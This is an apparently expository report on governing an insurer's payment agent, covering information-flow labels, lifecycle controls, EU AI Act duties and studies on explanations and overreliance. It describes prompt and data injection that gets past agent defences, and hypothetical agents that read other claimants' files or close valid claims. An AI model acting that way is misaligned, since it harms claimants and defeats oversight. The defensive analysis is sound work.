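When a policy blocks a legitimate action, a person can either approve the call or endorse the data, which changes its label to trusted. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains ten jobs for the agent, and a person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

Endorsing a whole document saves time, but if Novak endorses a long one after skimming it, any text planted in it also becomes trusted. For a change of bank details, it would be safer to confirm the account number separately and leave the rest of the letter untrusted.

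Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model about the labels and policies so it can take them into account when planning. They compared it with three other agents on AgentDojo. The results below are for o3-mini.

| Agent | Tasks completed without human help | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
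| Label checks only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

An insurer that already requires approval for every payment could use FIDES's labels to reduce the number of approvals, although FIDES looks restrictive compared with an agent that completes tasks freely. The study simulated the reviewers and assumed that they would stop every harmful call.

### Labels that spread, disappear or are wrong

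When the harness shortens a conversation by merging many messages into one summary, a single untrusted message causes the whole summary to be labelled untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately, or keeping untrusted results in variables as FIDES does. Odersky and colleagues point out that a value can also lose its label once it enters the model's conversation as ordinary text.

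Someone also has to choose the labels. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, text that appeared to come from the user contained a possible injection, but RTBAS did not track it because the text was labelled as trusted. An insurer would make the same mistake if it trusted every note in its claims database, including those that staff had pasted from claimants' emails.

Using a model to assign labels would save work, but the model would have to read the untrusted text, which could manipulate it. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which a model extracts specific facts and ordinary code makes the decision. The insurer can also avoid the problem for many documents by labelling them according to how they arrived, so that anything that comes through the upload page is labelled untrusted, whatever it contains.

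Policies can have gaps too. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that use false data instead of planted instructions. These attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal settings. A stricter setting, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped them all, but according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

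### Errors that labels do not stop

Information-flow control does not check whether the agent has understood its data or made a sensible decision. Kolluri and colleagues state that it cannot prevent hallucinations or misinterpretations and so cannot replace human approval in general.

Costa and colleagues describe a banking task in AgentDojo in which the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions because outsiders could have written them. The agent saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. The policy allowed the change because the agent had used only trusted data.

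The insurer's agent could similarly read €1,900 in the assessor's decision and pay €19,000 to the account on file. Labels would not prevent this, because all the data involved would be labelled trusted. They also would not stop the agent from closing valid claims to clear a backlog, because no outsider influences that choice. To catch these errors, the insurer has to compare the payment with the assessor's figure and require a valid reason for closing a claim.

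## Using the controls from design to retirement

The insurer's payment checks, labels and records work only while they match the running system, which keeps changing. Someone has to produce each control at the right time and give it to a person who can still change a decision.

| Stage | Explanation | Trace | Access limit | Who reads them and what they decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Which decisions will need reasons, and for whom | List of events to log | Tools, payees and the highest payment | The claims director decides whether an agent should pay claims at all |
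| Data and training | Features that drive the fraud score | Source and version of each dataset | Which staff can open claimants' files | Data scientists keep or remove a feature |
| Testing | Causes of failed runs | Full traces of test runs | A dummy payment tool | Testers fix, retest or reject the system |
| Release | Known weaknesses, in plain language | The approved configuration and its test results | Live credentials with a low ceiling | The claims manager accepts or refuses the system |
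| Operation | Reasons for claimants and reviewers | A record of each run | Gateway checks and approvals | Claims staff release or stop a payment |
| Change | Differences in behaviour between versions | Differences between configurations | No live credentials before re-approval | A reviewer approves, restricts or reverses the change |
| Incident | The probable cause | A protected copy of the run | Fewer permissions, or none | The incident lead decides whether to stop the agent and whom to tell |
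| Retirement | Reasons for decisions still in dispute | An archive with deletion dates | No working credentials | The records manager decides what to keep |

### Before release

Design determines what the insurer can explain later. If the claims director decides that every refusal must name a policy clause and the facts that make it apply, the developers can give the agent a refusal tool with a required field for each. Ordinary code can then confirm that the clause exists in the claimant's policy. If nobody considers this requirement until the first complaint, the insurer can explain that refusal only from whatever the agent happened to write.

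The insurer trains the fraud model itself, so it can remove a leaked case number from the data. It buys the language model behind the agent and does not control that model's training, so it can do the equivalent work only on what it adds, such as instructions, example cases and stored memories.

An agent that makes no mistakes in testing may still make them in use. If the agent pays wrongly with probability p, the chance of seeing no wrong payment in n independent test runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 300 runs without a mistake are compatible with an error rate as high as about 1%, and the insurer would need about 3,000 such runs to lower that limit to 0.1%. At 10,000 payments a month, an error rate of 0.1% means ten wrong payments a month, and real claims may be harder than the test claims.

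The insurer should therefore release the agent gradually. For the first few weeks, the agent could propose payments while staff make them. It could then pay up to €100 on one claim in twenty, and later up to €500 on all claims. Before each step, the manager should check the pass rate and read some of the failed runs, because a late payment and a payment to a stranger lower the pass rate by the same amount.

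### Operation, incidents and retirement

During operation, the gateway decides in a fraction of a second and Novak in a minute or two, while an auditor may spend days on one claim. Novak needs the proposed amount next to the invoice, and a 40-step trace would only slow the decision, but the auditor needs the whole trace. Staff should also read a random sample of runs that no monitor flagged, to find errors the monitors miss.

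After an incident, the order of work matters:

1. Withdraw the agent's payment credential.
2. Copy the trace, the memory and the configuration before anyone restarts or repairs the agent.
3. Search other runs for the same fault.
4. Find the cause and fix it.
5. Add the failed case to the permanent test set, so that every later version has to pass it.

Engineers are often tempted to start with the repair, which can destroy the evidence for the rest.

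When retiring an agent, the insurer needs a list of everything that can still act so that it can shut it off. This may include tokens, registrations with outside tool servers and scheduled tasks. A successor may also read the agent's memories. The archive has to stay readable, so somebody has to keep the decryption keys and the software that reads the logs. The insurer should also run any replays it needs for open disputes before the provider withdraws the model.

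### Why change is the hardest stage

People plan releases, but the system can also change without anyone at the insurer noticing. A change can invalidate evidence even about parts of the system that nobody modified.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | Error rates, resistance to planted instructions, accuracy of monitors | All tests, including attacks and monitoring tests |
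| New instructions | Behaviour on cases that the edit did not concern | All ordinary tasks, including some long enough for compaction |
| New tool description | The model's choice between similar tools | A review of the text, and tasks that use any of those tools |
| New tool behaviour behind the same description | Every result that relies on the tool | A daily test call with a known answer |
| Wider permissions | The largest loss the agent can cause | Attempts to make forbidden calls |
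| Retrained fraud model | The threshold for an investigation, and the baseline for explanations | A comparison of both models on the same claims |

A permission that seemed harmless can become dangerous when the model is replaced. For example, the agent may always have been able to search every claimant's file, which seemed harmless because it only ever opened the one it was working on. A more capable model may start reading similar claims to settle a difficult one, and so use one person's medical history in another person's case.

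An explanation also applies only to the model version that produced the score. A retrained fraud model might give the same claim the same score of 0.80, but because of the garage instead of the new account. If the insurer used this year's model to explain last year's decision, it would then give the claimant a false reason. The insurer therefore has to keep the old model for as long as anyone can dispute its scores.

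The insurer can manage the agent's configuration with a manifest that lists the exact model, instructions, tool descriptions, access policy, harness code and compaction settings. A hash of the manifest identifies the whole configuration. The gateway keeps a list of approved hashes and issues live credentials only to a configuration on the list. Editing one sentence of the instructions produces a new hash, and the agent cannot pay anyone until a named person approves the new configuration. The hash does not change if a provider updates a model without changing its name, so the insurer also needs a contract for a fixed version and a set of reference claims that it runs every day.

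If every spelling correction needed full re-approval, staff would soon work around the system. Automated tests may be enough for small wording edits, while a new model, a new tool or a wider permission should require the full tests and a person's signature. Changes that only remove permissions can take effect immediately, as in Progent, though the insurer should check afterwards that the agent can still do its work.

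### Rollback triggers

The insurer should decide before a release what will make it roll back to the old version, because afterwards people tend to find reasons to wait. Some events, such as a payment without a log entry, should trigger a rollback the first time they happen. The trigger for ordinary mistakes has to allow for chance variation in how often they occur.

Suppose version 17 of the agent makes two wrong payments per 1,000, and the insurer decides to withdraw version 18 if it makes six or more in its first 1,000 payments. If version 18 has the same error rate as version 17, the insurer has about a 2% chance of withdrawing it by mistake. If its error rate is four times as high, the insurer has about an 81% chance of withdrawing it. Lowering the threshold to four would catch more bad versions, but the insurer would also withdraw about one in seven versions that are as good as version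 17. The count depends on how quickly somebody finds the wrong payments, so an insurer that relies on the weekly bank reconciliation can withdraw a bad version a week late.

Going back to version 17 takes more than reinstalling it. A tool may no longer accept the old format, and the provider may have withdrawn the old model. The insurer has to restore the whole manifest and isolate any memories written since the change, because some may be false. If it cannot do this, it needs another safe state, such as one where the agent can read claims but only staff can pay them.

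### The EU AI Act's duties

The European Union's AI Act makes parts of this process legal duties for high-risk systems and divides them between the provider and the deployer. According to the definitions in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An insurer that builds an agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

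The European Commission's online edition of the Act gives the official wording of Articles 12 (logs), 13 (information), 14 (oversight), 26 (deployers) and 86 (explanations). Article 19 covers the provider's logs, and Article 72 covers the provider's monitoring after sale.

| Article | Who | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
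| 13 | Provider | Make outputs interpretable, and supply instructions that cover accuracy, risks, planned changes, oversight and logs |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures for the deployer to carry out | Enable people to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it safely |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls for a suitable period, at least six months |
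| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance after sale, under a written plan |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected |

The wording leaves many decisions to providers and deployers. Article 12 requires logs to be useful for spotting risks and substantial modifications, for monitoring after sale and for monitoring by the deployer, but it lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable", so it does not oblige every provider to add an explanation method. The six-month retention period for logs is a minimum, and is too short for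 an insurer whose customers can dispute a payment two years later. Other laws, including data protection law, can change the period.

Under Article 26, a deployer that suspects a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions can meet the article's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, and they keep the logs with the documents that law already requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends recording who reviews the system, what that person can decide, what triggers an intervention and where to escalate problems.

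None of these articles requires least privilege. Article 14 comes closest, since it requires a way to stop the system, but it doesn't limit what the system can do before then. An insurer could therefore have excellent logs and a stop button while still giving its agent far too much access.

### Dates and changes to existing systems

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

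The regulation did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 86, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives that date for the monitoring duty on some product-related systems. But the regulation did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The Act also exempts most systems already in use before those rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Someone who tried to enforce Article 86 before December 2027 would probably face both objections.

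The exemption also makes changes to a system legally important. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". Such a modification is one that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements) and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A company could avoid the new duties by leaving an old design unchanged, even if it needs improvement. That would be difficult with an agent, because providers regularly withdraw the language models that agents depend on.

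Providers can describe some changes in advance, and Article 13 requires them to list these in the instructions. An agent's provider might write that it will replace the language model only with one that passes a fixed set of tests. It is not yet clear whether authorities would accept such an open description. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to a document on IPEX, a platform for exchanges between EU parliaments.

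### Which duties reach a general-purpose agent

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's ordinary rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents. The Act has no separate category for them, so whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use.

The motor insurer's agent is probably not high-risk. The insurance category in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, the law firm William Fry's analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines, reports that systems used only for claims management fall outside this category. The fraud model should also fall outside it, since it doesn't price policies or concern life or health insurance. A pricing system for health insurance stays high-risk even if it also detects fraud, unless the fraud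 detection is really a separate system.

Some duties apply to the motor insurer anyway. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required that people dealing directly with an agent can tell that it is an AI system. The Act's prohibitions, including those on harmful manipulation, also apply. The insurer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but under the 2026 amendment it need not guarantee any particular level. The company that supplies the underlying model has separate duties, which are stricter if the model poses systemic risk.

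The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat an agent sold for any kind of office work as high-risk if its documents present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent ranking job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and the May 2026 version was a draft for consultation.

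A deployer can also become a provider. If the insurer starts pricing health policies with a general office agent that was not high-risk, it changes the agent's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. Connecting the agent to a new database could be enough to make this change. The Agentic AI Foundation, in *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, advises teams to review the classification whenever they change an agent's purpose, data access, tools or affected users. The insurer could add a classification check to the form for approving a new manifest.

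### The right to an explanation

A claimant may have a right to an explanation even if the agent is not high-risk, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects in any sector. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025, after a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract following an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn the personal data into that result.

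Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

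The Court's suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which the insurer can easily produce for the fraud model. Explaining the agent's refusals is harder, because the agent's own account of a refusal may not match what caused it. The refusal tool helps if ordinary code allows a refusal only when the recorded facts meet the conditions of the named clause. The insurer can then state the clause and the facts, and show that the refusal depended on them.

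It is uncertain whether the GDPR right applies when a person makes the final decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself because lenders relied on it heavily. The fraud score might also count as one if investigators nearly always follow it and this leads to refusals. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output, but only for high-risk uses in Annex III, and only where no other EU law already gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR. If an investigator refuses a motor claim after a brief look at the score, the claimant may have neither right.

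*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This is a useful test for the insurer's letters, whatever the law requires. A claimant has nothing to dispute in "Our system identified a high risk", but can check "the policy ended on 3 May and the accident was on 5 May" against a bank statement.

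### Standards and voluntary frameworks

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into specifications engineers can implement. Two drafts matter most for logs. ISO/IEC 24970 describes capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, roughly the subjects of Articles 12 to 14.

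In April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) still had to use drafts of the European standards. Drafts have no special legal effect, because providers are presumed to comply only if they follow a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. The insurer can use the drafts to choose its log fields now, but it should check for a later edition before relying on a draft.

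The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers some stages that the AI Act's articles barely mention, such as decommissioning systems safely and switching off systems that behave differently than intended. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. Its controls include event logs. A certificate can show that the insurer has a procedure for reviewing changes, but not that version 18 of the agent pays the right amounts. Following either document does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

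### What system logs miss about people

The record of the €12,000 payment shows that Novak approved it at 14:31, but not whether Novak opened the invoice, thought somebody else had checked it, or tried to correct the amount and gave up. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that, because of such gaps, logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about roles, delegation, checking and correction.

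The paper proposes that such logs also record:

- when authority passes between a person and the system
- the role the system was supposed to have, and the role it had in practice
- the points at which someone checked its work
- attempts to correct a mistake
- signs of whether the work rested on evidence
- who owned the final decision

One of its examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fare refunds. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected this. A complete log of the conversation would have recorded what the chatbot wrote, but not who at the airline was supposed to make sure it matched the refund policy.

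The legal part of the argument is open to dispute. Article 12 explicitly requires the names of the people who verify a result, but only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to require this everywhere. But it also requires traceability appropriate to a system's purpose, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how the system operates. They could hardly do that for an approval process without knowing what the approvers did. The proposal's practical value is also unproven, since the paper illustrates it with an invented hiring process and a past case.

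More detailed logging also reduces privacy and costs money. Timing how long Novak looks at each invoice is surveillance of an employee, and the insurer would need a lawful reason for it. Staff who know about the timer may leave invoices open without reading them. Writing a reason for each of 2,000 approvals a month, at half a minute each, would take staff nearly 17 hours, and many of the reasons would soon become stock phrases such as "checked, OK".

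The insurer can get much of the benefit with less intrusion. The approval screen already has to show the invoice and the amount, so the harness can record which version of the screen Novak saw and whether Novak changed anything. The harness can require a written reason only for large payments or when Novak overrides a warning. The insurer can also name one person in the manifest as the owner of each type of decision, which takes a few minutes per release and doesn't require monitoring staff.

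## Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can help Novak or a fraud investigator stop an AI system's mistake only if it makes them more likely to reject a wrong output. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance. Many experiments have tested whether explanations improve people's decisions, but far fewer have tested whether they reduce overreliance.

### What the experiments compare

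| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| People with explained AI, and people with no AI | The combined effect of the AI's answers and the explanations |
| People with explained AI, and people with plain AI (the same answers without explanations) | What the explanations add |
| People with explained AI and with plain AI, only in cases where the AI is wrong | Whether the explanations help people catch errors |

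To test whether explanations help people catch errors, a study has to compare people who see the AI's answers with explanations to people who see the answers alone. If the comparison group has no AI at all, any improvement may come from the answers rather than the explanations.

Even then, average accuracy can hide a fall in the number of errors people catch. A person's accuracy with AI is

accuracy = a × c₁ + (1 − a) × c₂

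Here a is the share of cases the AI gets right, c₁ is the person's accuracy in those cases, and c₂ is the person's accuracy when the AI is wrong. Suppose the fraud model is right about 90 claims in 100. When investigators see only its scores, they decide correctly on 90% of those claims and 50% of the other ten, for 86 correct decisions. Now suppose persuasive explanations raise c₁ to 94% and lower c₂ to 30%. Investigators then make 87.6 correct decisions per 100 claims, but they catch only three of the model's ten errors instead of five.

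### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). People using AI with explanations were more accurate than people working without AI by 0.52 standard deviations, but more accurate than people using AI without explanations by only 0.09. The standard deviation here measures how much accuracy varies between individuals.

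If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these differences are about 5 points over unaided people and 1 point over people with plain AI. A randomly chosen person with explained AI would then do better than a random unaided person about 64% of the time, and better than a random person with plain AI about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. These conversions assume that accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

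Even the small estimated benefit over AI without explanations may be too high. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the true average could be zero. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but chance could explain these differences.

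An effect this small is hard to detect in a single experiment. Researchers who compare two separate groups need roughly 15.7/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference d. That is 58 people per group for a difference of 0.52 but about 1,900 for 0.09. Comparing the same people with and without explanations requires fewer people, but most of the experiments below had under 120 participants. Some of them would therefore contradict one another by chance even if explanations had the same small effect in all of them.

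Haag included only tasks with a right and a wrong answer, and measured only accuracy. Explanations might still save time or help people learn, and a claimant may need one for reasons unrelated to the investigator's accuracy.

### Reasoning text for radiologists

A language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, which might help more than a chart of how much each input contributed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, a model now long outdated, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step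 reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. The interval for the 7.2-point difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the benefit of seeing the reasoning could be very small.

The reasoning group also received slightly better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it did not. Reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this gap. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, and the difference was not statistically significant. They point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where AI advice mattered most.

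When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with reasoning and 30.6% of the time with only the diagnosis and any brief comment that came with it. These figures give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise bad advice. Radiologists did worse with the list of five diagnoses, following a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. A list may make people feel that it covers every possibility.

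The quality of the reasoning also had little influence. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists accepted it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was faulty. If they had used the reasoning to check the diagnosis, faulty reasoning should have made them more doubtful.

The model alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so on balance the radiologists lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice.

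### Explanations of medical images

Three studies of medical images measured clinicians' accuracy with AI alone and then with AI plus explanations. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. The explanations named visible warning signs, such as black dots at the edge, and outlined them on the image. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports the same comparison with an improved system. In the third study, neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, with heat maps as explanations. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies.

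| Study | No AI | Plain AI | Explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images, 2024 (116 clinicians) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Skin images, 2025 (76 dermatologists) | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain scans (35 neurosurgeons) | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Only the 2025 study found a statistically significant benefit from the explanations. Its researchers suggest the result differed from 2024 because the newer AI was more accurate and showed only the explanation it was most confident in, and because participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for each image.

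Part of the gain could also come from looking twice, because in 2025 everyone diagnosed 16 images with plain AI and then the same 16 with explanations. The researchers reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. A group that saw the images twice with plain AI would have shown whether the second look mattered. The gain of 2.8 points is also less than half an image per person, and 20 of the 76 dermatologists did worse with explanations.

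Reviews can make explanations look more useful than they are by failing to separate their effect from that of the AI's answers. Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved clinical decisions. They include the neurosurgeon study because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of this rise came from the AI's answers, and the heat maps added no significant improvement.

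In one study in the review, conducted during real work, an emergency department gave 45 physicians an accurate AI system with heat maps, and they did not change their diagnoses. An explanation cannot prevent an error if the person ignores both it and the system's answer.

### When the AI is wrong

In a well-known early test, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to find the cause of patients' breathing failure (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, *JAMA*, 2023). The test used models that the researchers had deliberately biased, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Heat maps showed which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, which could have revealed that it was relying on the wrong part of the image.

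Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant, so the heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from the bias.

Later studies with other kinds of explanation had similar results. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic conditions from photographs of faces. Each gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction with or without an explanation, and answered again. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong about a third of the time.

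| Experiment | Measure when the AI was wrong | Plain AI | Explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Change in accuracy, compared with no AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | Agreement with the AI | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Sümer and colleagues | Change in accuracy after seeing the prediction | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Spitzer and colleagues, faulty reasoning | Agreement with the AI | 30.6% | 30.4% |

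The experiments used different tasks and measures, so only the last two columns within each row can be compared with each other. Explanations did not clearly change how much harm the wrong answers did in any of the experiments.

The geneticists' confidence fell more after a wrong prediction when they had explanations than when they did not. The explanations may have made them suspicious, but did not lead to better answers. With 31 participants, the difference in confidence could also be due to chance.

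Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only six used an experiment designed to measure whether explanations made clinicians safer or more prone to overreliance. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of predictions even though the researchers had deliberately included errors. The systems in the two studies that found a benefit both had features meant to counter overreliance. One gave contrasting explanations, like the two sides in a court case, and the other made it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking.

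Most studies in the review that measured trust found that explanations increased it. Higher trust is a poor sign of safety, since trust helps only when the AI is reliable. In the 2024 skin study, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, but did not significantly improve the diagnoses.

### Explaining a model's bias

An explanation can also describe a weakness of the whole model. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed people a chart of how strongly a model favoured one ethnic group and which inputs contributed to this. The 48 non-expert participants decided whether to grant parole to invented candidates. The researchers used no real model. They made the recommendations right half the time and generated the charts from random numbers.

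The charts did not improve overall accuracy, although a larger share of the decisions to deny parole were correct. The main reported benefit was fairness, measured as the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates. This gap was smallest when participants saw the charts, as was the gap between men and women.

| | No AI | Plain AI | AI with bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
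| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap by ethnicity | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected by chance without any bias | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The last row is a separate calculation that assumes an unbiased person gets each decision right with probability 0.6. With eight decisions, that person judges only four candidates from each group, so one more correct decision raises the accuracy for that group by 25 points. Large gaps in accuracy between the groups are therefore normal, and they shrink as the number of decisions grows.

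Before the experiment, Daish and colleagues simulated the effect of having unequal numbers of decisions in each condition and found that it was not significant. But the gaps they report follow the pattern expected by chance so closely that the charts may have had little or no effect on fairness. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers would show whether they affect it.

### Effort and persuasion

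One proposed reason for the weak results is that people do not read explanations carefully. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then after seeing an AI's suggestion. As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one of the explanations. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction.

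The hidden instruction was in an easy case, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already chosen. Across all cases, participants spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The 2025 skin study, which tracked eye movements, found a similar pattern. With AI that gave explanations, dermatologists' eyes paused on the screen an average of 22.7 times when they disagreed with the AI and 16.7 times when they agreed.

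People reasonably spend more effort on cases where they disagree with the model, so they look least carefully at errors they would also have made themselves. If an investigator already suspects a claimant and the fraud model wrongly gives the claim a high score, the investigator is unlikely to study the explanation and notice the mistake.

Participants who took less than two seconds over the second decision were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds. The slow decisions were probably harder, so this does not show that reading explanations is useless, but requiring staff to keep an explanation open for 20 seconds would not necessarily help.

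Explanations that people do read can persuade them whether or not the AI is right. Spillner and colleagues showed participants the importance of each feature as highlighting, a bar chart or text. With the text, the odds that participants would change their minds were more than six times those with no explanation. Among people with no AI experience who read the text, 76.7% switched to the AI's answer when it was right and 73.3% switched when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience were better at telling the difference (51.1% and 36.9%), but they also rejected about half of the good advice. This analysis was exploratory, and some of the groups were small.

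Language models write fluent explanations whether their answers are good or bad, and those explanations can leave out what influenced the model. A manager who finds an agent's reasoning for a payment convincing has therefore learned little about whether the payment is correct.

### Expertise

The evidence does not clearly show whether experts or beginners benefit more from explanations. Experts might be better at spotting bad explanations, but beginners might have more to learn from good ones. In the 2024 skin study, clinicians with more experience of examining skin images gained slightly more from explanations. The 2025 study found no link between experience and benefit, although it measured experience in years rather than by how often people did the work.

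He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, found that an AI system that explained its recommendations made junior clinicians significantly better at choosing insulin doses but hardly changed senior clinicians' choices. The juniors' improvement may have come from the recommended doses as well as the explanations. Both groups became more confident, although the senior clinicians' accuracy improved little.

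An insurer should therefore not assume that bad explanations won't mislead experienced investigators, or that new investigators will learn from good ones. It can test both assumptions by giving both groups old claims with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong.

### Missing feedback

People can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out when it was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review to see whether a lack of feedback explains the review's disappointing results. Only 10 of the studies told participants the correct answer after each case. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

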